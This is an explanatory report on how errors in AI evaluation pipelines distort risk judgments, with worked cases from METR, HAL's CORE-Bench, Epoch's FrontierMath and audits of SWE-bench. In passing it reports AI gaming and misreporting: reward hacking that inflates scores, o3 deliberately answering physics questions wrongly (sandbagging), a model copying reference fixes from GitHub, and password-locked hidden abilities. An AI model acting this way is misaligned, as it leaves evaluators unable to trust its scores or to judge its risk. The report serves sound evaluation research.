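# Errors in AI capability and safety evaluations and their effect on judgments of risk

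## How a model is tested and where errors enter

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. AI developers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent organisations run evaluations to judge how dangerous a model is, and developers weigh the results when deciding whether to release it. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could break into a computer network or help a person do so. Others measure misalignment, a failure to behave as developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, and vice versa.

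Both kinds of test run on software, which has its own faults. A model's reported score depends on the version of the model, the program that lets it act, the simulated workplace, the scoring code and the statistics, which together make up the *evaluation pipeline*. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat the pipeline as a measuring instrument and warn that a model may fail a task it is able to do because the task is ambiguous or the test software is broken.

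The testing process is most complicated for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and act on files, programs or websites. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's attempt at a task into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, tools and limits. During execution, the model repeatedly picks an action and receives the result, for a handful to thousands of steps. The outputs are the final submission and its grade.

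The *scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. The *task environment* consists of the files, machines, tools and simulated users that the model works with. The *harness* starts each attempt, hosts the task environment, records what happens and calls the *grader*, which is the code, model or person that decides whether the attempt passed. The *run log* is the full record of what the model received, did and submitted in one attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* instead uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "transcript" for the run log.

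### One test from start to finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes much sooner than the person would. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find their lengths, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or estimates the length where it has no reliable time.

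A test begins with a *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model at one point in its training. METR (2026) published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a checkpoint that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". If a developer keeps training a model after handing over a checkpoint, the score is for a version that the public never uses.

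METR next tries the model on a small development set, separate from the tasks that will count, to choose and adjust a scaffold. The scaffold may be a general one such as ReAct or a commercial coding product such as Claude Code or Codex. This is part of *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the best a model can do through prompts, tools, budget or further training. The adjustments target "spurious" failures, which METR (2024) defined in guidelines for testers as failures that are unrelated to underlying ability and can be removed by a small fix that helps on nearly every task. For example, a failure is spurious if the agent code accidentally cuts off the task instructions, but real if the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR also described an intermediate category, "tradeoffs", in which a fix for one task may do harm on another, as with an agent so careful that it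 exhausts its budget. METR offered the whole scheme as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". If evaluators settle for a scaffold that suits the model badly, they mistake the scaffold's limits for the model's.

METR then runs the model on the larger test set, with six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. (That total fits a suite of 170 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 in January, and six runs of each would make 1,368.) The runs should take a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and METR restarts runs. A harness with the wrong time limit can stop a run that was on its way to a solution. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that even ordinary differences in infrastructure configuration can shift coding scores by more than the few percentage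 points that often separate the top models.

In each run, the agent works in a task environment. A corrupted file can make the task harder than its designers intended, and so can a bot filter that blocks the agent from a service the human testers could use. A grader then scores the agent's submission, and it can reject a correct answer if it accepts only one exact form.

Before METR accepts these scores, it checks whether the model had enough budget and searches the runs for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review each flagged run and decide its score. The rule they use can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring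 Rules* (2026), METR's June 2026 test of the model gave a horizon of 11.3 hours when apparent cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The larger figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

The passes and failures then go into a curve. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, $p$, falls smoothly as the human time for a task, $t$, grows:

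$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Software finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a family of similar tasks.

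An error entered at this step too. METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modelling that its code had wrongly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. The correction on 3 March cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

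Last, the evaluator compares the result with a danger threshold or makes a broader judgment of risk. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement with respect to two dangers, automated AI research and models that copy themselves and run outside human control. Some thresholds do not refer to a test score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which is set at AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. An evaluator *rules out* a dangerous capability by concluding from a test result that the model lacks it. That conclusion is unreliable if an error earlier in the testing process lowered the score.

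### False fails, false passes and broken tasks

Suppose an agent must read a file of customer orders and write the total for each month to a new file. The grader compares the new file with stored answers.

One model adds up the orders correctly and saves the result as "totals.csv", but the grader checks only for "monthly.csv", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, and reports a failure. This is a *false fail*, an attempt that should have passed but that the grader scored as a failure. Another model copies the stored answers from a neighbouring folder without adding anything up, and the grader reports a success. This is a *false pass*, an attempt that should have failed but that the grader scored as a success. If the order file is empty, no agent can produce the totals, and the grader accurately reports a failure. This is a *broken task*, one whose instructions, environment or tests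 are so faulty that the evaluator can learn little about the model from the result.

The terms "false fail" and "false pass" apply to single attempts, while "broken" applies to a task. If the missing file name makes nearly every correct attempt fail, those are false fails and the task is also broken. Anthropic's guide reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found a similar problem, in which the instructions ask for a script without saying where to put it, but the tests assume a particular place.

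Whether a grade is wrong sometimes depends on what the designers wanted to measure. In a flight-booking problem from the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found and used a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the attempt, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer than the expected one. The grade is a false fail if the task was meant to test service to the customer, but it looks defensible if the task was meant to test whether an agent keeps to the spirit of a policy.

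As a rule of thumb, Anthropic suggests that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken. This rule is hard to apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that lacks the capability should also fail every time. Anthropic also suggests writing a reference solution, a known correct answer, and confirming that it passes the grader, which helps to tell the two cases apart. Without this check, repeated failures are weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

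### Which errors understate risk

An error *understates risk* when it makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and *overstates risk* when it makes a model look more dangerous. Which one it does depends on the kind of test.

| What the test measures | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | False fail: the grader rejects a successful attempt | Understates risk |
| Dangerous capability | False pass: the grader accepts a failed attempt or a reward hack | Overstates risk |
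| Refusals or misbehaviour | The grader misses bad conduct | Understates risk |
| Refusals or misbehaviour | The grader marks acceptable conduct as bad | Overstates risk |

A false pass overstates risk in a hacking test, where passing means that the model broke in, but understates it in a refusal test, where passing means that the model declined to help.

Refusals can also cause errors in capability tests. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which models declined a task or stopped engaging with it and were scored as unable to do it. METR's 2024 guidelines class ethical refusals as spurious failures, since a small amount of further training would probably remove them. Someone who stole a model or downloaded one with public weights could do that training, so a score that counts refusals as inability understates the risk from such a person.

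The same guidelines are deliberately designed to avoid underestimating a model's abilities. They allow evaluators to repair spurious failures, or even count them as successes, but say that discretion over which runs to drop or repeat should never lower the total score, and that a noticeable drop after such changes is a sign of gaming. METR wrote them when a leading worry was that a developer would weaken a model for the test and so understate its risk. Reward hacking causes the opposite error by inflating the score. When METR's reviewers now re-score a hack as a failure, the total drops, which is correct if the aim is to measure ability at the intended task.

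Time horizons are an exception to the table, because a false fail on a five-minute task can raise a strong model's horizon and so overstate risk. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which increases the task length at which it predicts 50% success for a strong model. METR tested this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success almost doubled.

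### What does not count as an error

An error, in the sense used so far, means that something did not work as its designers intended. Much criticism of AI tests instead concerns *design limits*, which are gaps between what a test measures, even when it works perfectly, and what people want to know. For example, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of METR's tasks are extremely unrealistic. METR grants much of this, saying that its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and allow automatic scoring, which makes them "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. A reader who takes an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do a full day of any professional's work will overrate the model, even though nothing in the pipeline has malfunctioned.

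A test's range also limits what it can measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Their update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

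The same limit on a test can count as a fault or as part of the design, depending on what the evaluator concludes from the result. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget that cuts an agent off early. If the evaluator claims to measure the agent's general ability to mount cyberattacks, the cut-off distorts the measurement. If the claim covers only this model with this scaffold and this budget, the score is accurate but may not carry over to other conditions.

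Statistical choices need similar care. The penalty that METR removed in March was a mistake, while the choice of curve is a matter of judgment that can affect results more. METR found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This changes how to interpret METR's numbers but does not show that they were miscalculated.

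Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that performing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should therefore answer some of them wrongly. The resulting low score looks the same as one caused by a false fail or a poor scaffold and also understates risk, but repairing the grader or the tools will not correct it. The run log may reveal sandbagging if it includes the model's reasoning. METR's 2024 guidelines also suggest that evaluators try their procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure fails to bring out the hidden ability, a low score from the same procedure on another model is poor evidence that the ability is missing.

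## Case reports: scores that evaluators had to correct

Evaluators sometimes correct a published result after finding a fault in their own scoring or analysis. These case reports are direct evidence that pipeline errors change scores, because the same evaluator reports the cause of the error and the scores before and after the fix. The changes range from two percentage points on a mathematics test to more than fifty on a test of scientific reproduction.

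### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares models on the same benchmarks with the same scaffolds, describes the most difficult version on its page *CORE-Bench Hard*. The agent receives only the paper's code and must install the software the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the output. In late 2025 HAL ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on this version and reported a score of 42%.

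Within days, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told HAL that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as its scaffold, and that some of its remaining failures were grading errors. Sayash Kapoor of HAL reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post, that HAL spent three days checking Carlini's results. With Claude Code the model scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the grading was corrected.

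The larger part of the change came from the scaffold. HAL had built its own, called CORE-Agent, so that it could swap one model for another and keep everything else the same. It assumed that a scaffold that suited one model would suit the rest. The automatic grader's scores for four Anthropic models show how badly that assumption held:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
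| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Anyone who relied on the first column would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at reproducing research than the older Opus 4.1, but in the second column Opus 4.5 scores higher. The leaderboard lists a single run for each of these scores, and its percentages fit a set of 45 tasks. The nine-point drop for Opus 4.1 is therefore a difference of four tasks and could be chance. The gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is unlikely to be.

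Kapoor was unsure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. CORE-Agent did not malfunction, so 42% was an accurate score for Opus 4.5 in that scaffold, but it was far too low as an estimate of what the model could do. Kapoor notes that most published evaluation results leave out which scaffold the tester used.

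The grading errors were faults in the ordinary sense. When HAL's researchers built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times by hand and used the spread of the results to decide which answers to accept. The rule was a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The textbook formula for such an interval, with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ from $n$ runs, is

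$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

For three runs, the multiplier $t$ is about 4.3, so the grader accepts any answer within roughly five standard deviations of the mean. If the runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the grader accepts answers from about 0.77 to 0.87.

The rule was strictest on the papers that were easiest to reproduce exactly, those whose code gives the same result every time. Three runs of 0.82 have a standard deviation of zero, which shrinks the interval to a single point. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, and a different machine or library version can change the last digits, so an agent that correctly reproduced the paper might submit 0.8200000001 and fail.

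Other tasks had instructions that could be validly read in several ways, but the grader accepted only one reading. In some cases Opus 4.5 used a slightly different technique from the one the researchers had in mind, and the grader rejected its correct answer. HAL's researchers read the model's answers on eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. The task had worked when they first checked it, but it was broken by the time of the test.

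These published counts do not quite agree. A score of 78% on 45 tasks means 35 passes and 10 failures, but Kapoor's post lists eight answers re-graded as correct, one task removed and two failures left, a total of 11 tasks. The leaderboard gives the final score as 95.5%, or 42 passes out of 44. If the agent had failed the removed task, only seven failures can have become passes, and the eighth re-graded answer must have passed already. If the agent had passed the removed task, all eight became passes and the counts agree, but then the original 78% included a pass on a task that HAL considers impossible. The final score is the same either way.

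This run is the only one on the leaderboard with a hand-checked score, 95.5%. Sonnet 4.5's 62% with Claude Code comes from the automatic grader, which may have rejected some of its correct answers too. A fair comparison of the two models therefore uses their automatic scores, 78% and 62%.

The repairs also affected HAL's decision to open a private collection of papers, which it had set aside to use once an agent passed 80% on the original set. The automatic grader left Opus 4.5 with Claude Code one task short of that threshold, and HAL did not decide to open the collection until after the hand check. If an evaluator ties a safety measure to a score, a few false fails can likewise keep a model below the threshold that triggers the measure.

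### METR's flattened curves

Errors in statistical analysis can be harder to notice than grading errors, because every individual run looks normal. To choose a model's horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$, METR's software looks for the highest value of

$$L = \sum_{t} w_t \left[ S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t) \log (1 - p_t) \right]$$

Here $S_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that passed, and $p_t$ is the chance of success the curve predicts. The weight $w_t$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. $L$ is high when the curve predicts high chances of success on tasks the model passed and low chances on tasks it failed.

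Until 3 March 2026, as METR explains in its March note, the code maximised a different quantity:

$$10 L - \beta^2$$

The extra term is called *regularisation*, and statisticians often add it to stop a fit from settling on extreme values when data are sparse. Here it penalised steep slopes, which flattened the curves. The note's author found no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, although pulling each model's slope towards the average of all models might be sensible. METR's code still contains the term but now multiplies $L$ by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

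A shallower slope changes the horizon because the curve rotates around the region where the data are. Suppose a strong model passes two thirds of its four-hour tasks and a weak one passes a third of its 20-minute tasks. If the fitted curve keeps to those points while the slope falls from 1 to 0.8, the horizons move as follows:

| Invented model | Slope $\beta$ | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
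| Strong | 1.0 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Strong | 0.8 | 9 hours 31 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Weak | 1.0 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Weak | 0.8 | 8 minutes 25 seconds | 1 minute 29 seconds |

The figures come from METR's formula for the task length at which a model has a chance $p$ of success, $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. Real fits do not keep a point exactly fixed, but METR reports the same pattern. The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. It generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models, with the largest effect on earlier models.

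For a strong model, the mistake overstated risk judged by the 50% horizon and understated risk judged by the 80% horizon. It also made progress look somewhat faster than it was, because the weak models are mostly older and people usually quote the 50% horizon.

AIgazine reported METR's original time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98. The correction lowered the estimate by about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had added the model on 20 February, according to the update log on its time-horizon page, so the higher figure stood for 11 days.

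This change was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already described. In January, METR (2026) put the error bars on its horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. It said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Defensible choices in the analysis also changed Opus 4.6's time horizon more than the mistake did. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. When METR fitted every model's curve with the same slope, the horizon was roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. Of the curves METR tried, this one best predicted results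 on task families that it had held out of the fit.

A wide confidence interval does not make the mistake harmless. The interval reflects chance variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled, not a coding error that shifts every strong model's results in the same direction. Running more tests would not have averaged that error away.

METR has also corrected faults in its graders, though it reported them in less detail. When it revised its suite in January 2026, METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. It gave general reasons for these changes: confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to reward-hack, and errors in scoring functions. METR also added 73 tasks and published only one new estimate for each model it retested, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the scoring errors.

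### FrontierMath: wrong questions and lost answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. Models submit each answer as a short Python function, and a program runs it and checks the output. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the 50 hardest problems, records two corrections on 23 January 2026.

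One problem had a faulty grader that rejected correct answers. The models' answers were still on file and valid, so Epoch AI could regrade them without rerunning the models. Five entries had solved the problem: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. All are OpenAI models, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark. The error did not lower weaker models' scores, because they had not solved the problem.

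The other problem had an error in its wording. Regrading could not fix this, because the models had answered the wrong question. Epoch corrected the text and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Limiting the rerun to these models saved money but was slightly unfair, because lower-scoring models had no chance to solve the corrected problem.

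Epoch reports scores on its 48 private problems, so each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points and the two problems together are worth 4.2. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19%, plus or minus 6 points. Correcting the two problems could therefore change the order of two closely matched models, but it would hardly change anyone's view of how good AI is at research mathematics.

A third mistake in the changelog, on a public sample problem, is a clear case of a false fail. The problem's text contained an error, and several models correctly answered the question as printed. The grader marked them wrong because its answer key was for the question the author had meant to ask. Epoch fixed the text but did not update the scores, because it uses the public problems only as illustrations.

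Server errors can also lower a score. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, three of its 48 attempts never finished because the developer's servers kept returning errors through at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them as incorrect. The model would have scored 20% instead of 19% if it had solved those three problems at the same rate as the rest, and 25% if it had solved all three.

The range is much wider for xAI's Grok 4, which scored 2% by solving one problem. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally scored these as failures because it was working to a tight deadline. If Grok 4 had succeeded on the lost attempts at the same rate as on the others, its score would barely have changed. If it had succeeded on all eight, it would have scored 19%. Epoch AI published the number of lost attempts beside the score, so readers can work out both figures, whereas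 the 2% alone would have looked like simple inability to solve the problems.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately leave a known source of false fails in place. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, random guessing earns 25%. Epoch AI reports that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, and two models from Mistral did about as badly. These models often failed to write their answers in the required format, and the grader gives no credit for badly formatted answers. Following a format is a kind of skill, but a score below chance is almost useless for judging how much science a model knows.

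Errors like these can also affect results beyond the benchmark where they began. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI fits the whole index together, so new data can slightly shift the values of models whose own results have not changed. Correcting one benchmark can therefore change the published value of a model whose own results did not contain the error.

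### What published corrections leave out

These cases explain how particular errors arose and how much they mattered. They are a poor guide to how common errors are, because a fault that nobody looks for produces no correction. METR drew attention to its own mistake, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among its winter publications. An evaluator that never checked its code would have fewer corrections on record, even if it made just as many errors.

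FrontierMath shows that early corrections to a benchmark can cover only a small share of its errors. In January 2026, the corrections covered two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 4%. In May, the notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, most of which Epoch believed to be real. By June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, together 38% of the tier and about nine times the January share.

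Published corrections may also be a biased sample of errors, because developers have good reason to complain about a false fail and much less reason to report a false pass. Carlini works for the company whose model had scored badly, and he had the skill and access to show that the score was too low. Kapoor's post mentions false passes in TauBench, a customer-service benchmark whose grader counted empty responses as successes. An outsider has to find a bug like that, because it benefits the developer.

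Some discrepancies never lead to corrections because nobody can trace their cause. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify the exact cause, because benchmark administrators often do not publish their prompts. Epoch also suggests that its FrontierMath scores may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems.

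Grading errors can also stay hidden until agents improve. When HAL's researchers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and Kapoor writes that many of the grading errors surfaced only once agents became strong. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks will answer correctly on only about a fifth of those with faulty graders, so its few false fails are easy to miss among its many genuine failures. Once an agent can solve nearly every task, most of its recorded failures may be grading errors. HAL found that automatic grading was adequate for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, and that a person had to read the answers for the rest. For a related reason, METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, since a few broken tasks could distort a measure that allows so few failures.

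The usual precautions did not prevent this. HAL's researchers had run every paper's code themselves and confirmed the results, which goes further than the reference solution Anthropic recommends. A reference solution cannot show that the grader will accept a correct answer its designers did not expect, and weak agents give too few such answers for anyone to notice the problem. In a test for a dangerous capability, the grader may therefore fail the first model that succeeds by an unexpected route. Unless someone reads the model's answers, the evaluator will then conclude that it lacks an ability it has just shown.

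## Audits of test tasks: how many are broken

In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked sets of test tasks, mostly from coding benchmarks, and counted the broken ones. Their estimates for the two benchmarks they studied most closely range from 4% of tasks to about a third. Much of that spread comes from how each group chose and checked its tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a written issue, such as a bug report, with the code change a human wrote to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before that change, and writes its own change. The grader then runs hidden tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. An attempt must pass every test to be marked as a pass.

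Some of these tests were written around details of the human-written change, so they could reject other correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

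The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limitations or to faulty problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports the results of its audit. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

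Of the 138 problems audited, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. One problem asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The human fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. Its description covers only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three.

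The 59.4% is a rate for problems that a strong model struggled with, and it says little about the other 362. The most that the audit supports for the whole benchmark is a lower bound:

$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82 \qquad\qquad \frac{82}{500} \approx 16\%$$

At least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified (16%) are flawed. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

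The audit also gives a rough check on Anthropic's rule of thumb that a task is probably broken if a leading model always fails it. OpenAI's selection was looser, since o3 may have occasionally solved some of the 138 problems. About three in five were flawed, and the other 56 had no serious fault. An evaluator who discarded all 138 would have lost those 56, and hard, sound problems are the ones that distinguish strong models from one another.

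### Memorised solutions

Models sometimes solve flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one, which involves the web framework Django, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The projects are public, and the model had apparently learned the answer in training.

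To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 had the description, the human fix and the tests, and it could vary its prompts over 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away itself. Every model tested could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. OpenAI did not publish the share of problems affected or how many points memory adds to a score.

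When a model passes a task by remembering the fix from training, the code works and the grade is right, but the pass is poor evidence that the model could repair a bug it had never seen. Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting ordinary correct answers, but a model that remembers the expected answer can still pass them. Two models of equal skill can therefore score differently because one saw more of the benchmark in training.

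Memorization may also have distorted the audit. If o3 had memorized a fix, it would have solved that problem consistently, and the engineers would never have reviewed it. Some of the 362 problems they did not review could therefore be broken.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI maintains. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several programming languages. They require larger code changes than the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each includes human-written requirements. In eight months, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

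OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports a second audit. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 by two routes:

- **Investigator agents.** Agents built on OpenAI's Codex ran tests, read the project's code and studied failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
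- **Engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI rounded this to about 30% and sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts omit something that the hidden tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer. Misleading prompts steer the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30).

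The pass rate makes it possible to work out how many broken tasks the best model must have passed. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure fell on a broken task, some broken tasks are left over:

$$200 - 144 = 56$$

On the engineers' count, the same sum gives 105.

Only some of these 56 or more passes can be false passes. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in about 30 of the 200 tasks, so at least 26 of the passes came on tasks where the tests or the prompt should have made a correct solution fail. The model must have met the hidden requirement anyway, by luck, by following the project's conventions, from memory, or by looking up the published fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) document such lookups in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and only 237 of those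 passes remained after they blocked the site. The task images also contained later code history that included the fix.

Adding the share of broken tasks to the score doesn't correct it, because the result would be 107.7%. Removing the 200 broken tasks leaves 531, and the corrected score could be anything from 73%, if the model had passed all 200, to 100%, if it had passed only 56 of them. Without the results for each task, nobody can tell whether 80.3% was too high or too low.

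OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it.

### Other counts for the same benchmark

Others had reported problems earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation. Its writer had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault found was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the required function. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The audit also found inflated requirements, which spell out details that no test checks, as well as tests that were overly strict or plainly wrong, including one that expects the output of a bug that the project later fixed. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

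Datacurve's audit in May also drew tasks at random. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve took 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had a language model judge whether the code solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. If the 24% rate held for every model on the whole benchmark, a perfect model would score only 76%, but the best model scored 80.3%. The rate is probably too high for the strongest models or for the benchmark as a whole, which is not surprising with a sample of 30 tasks.

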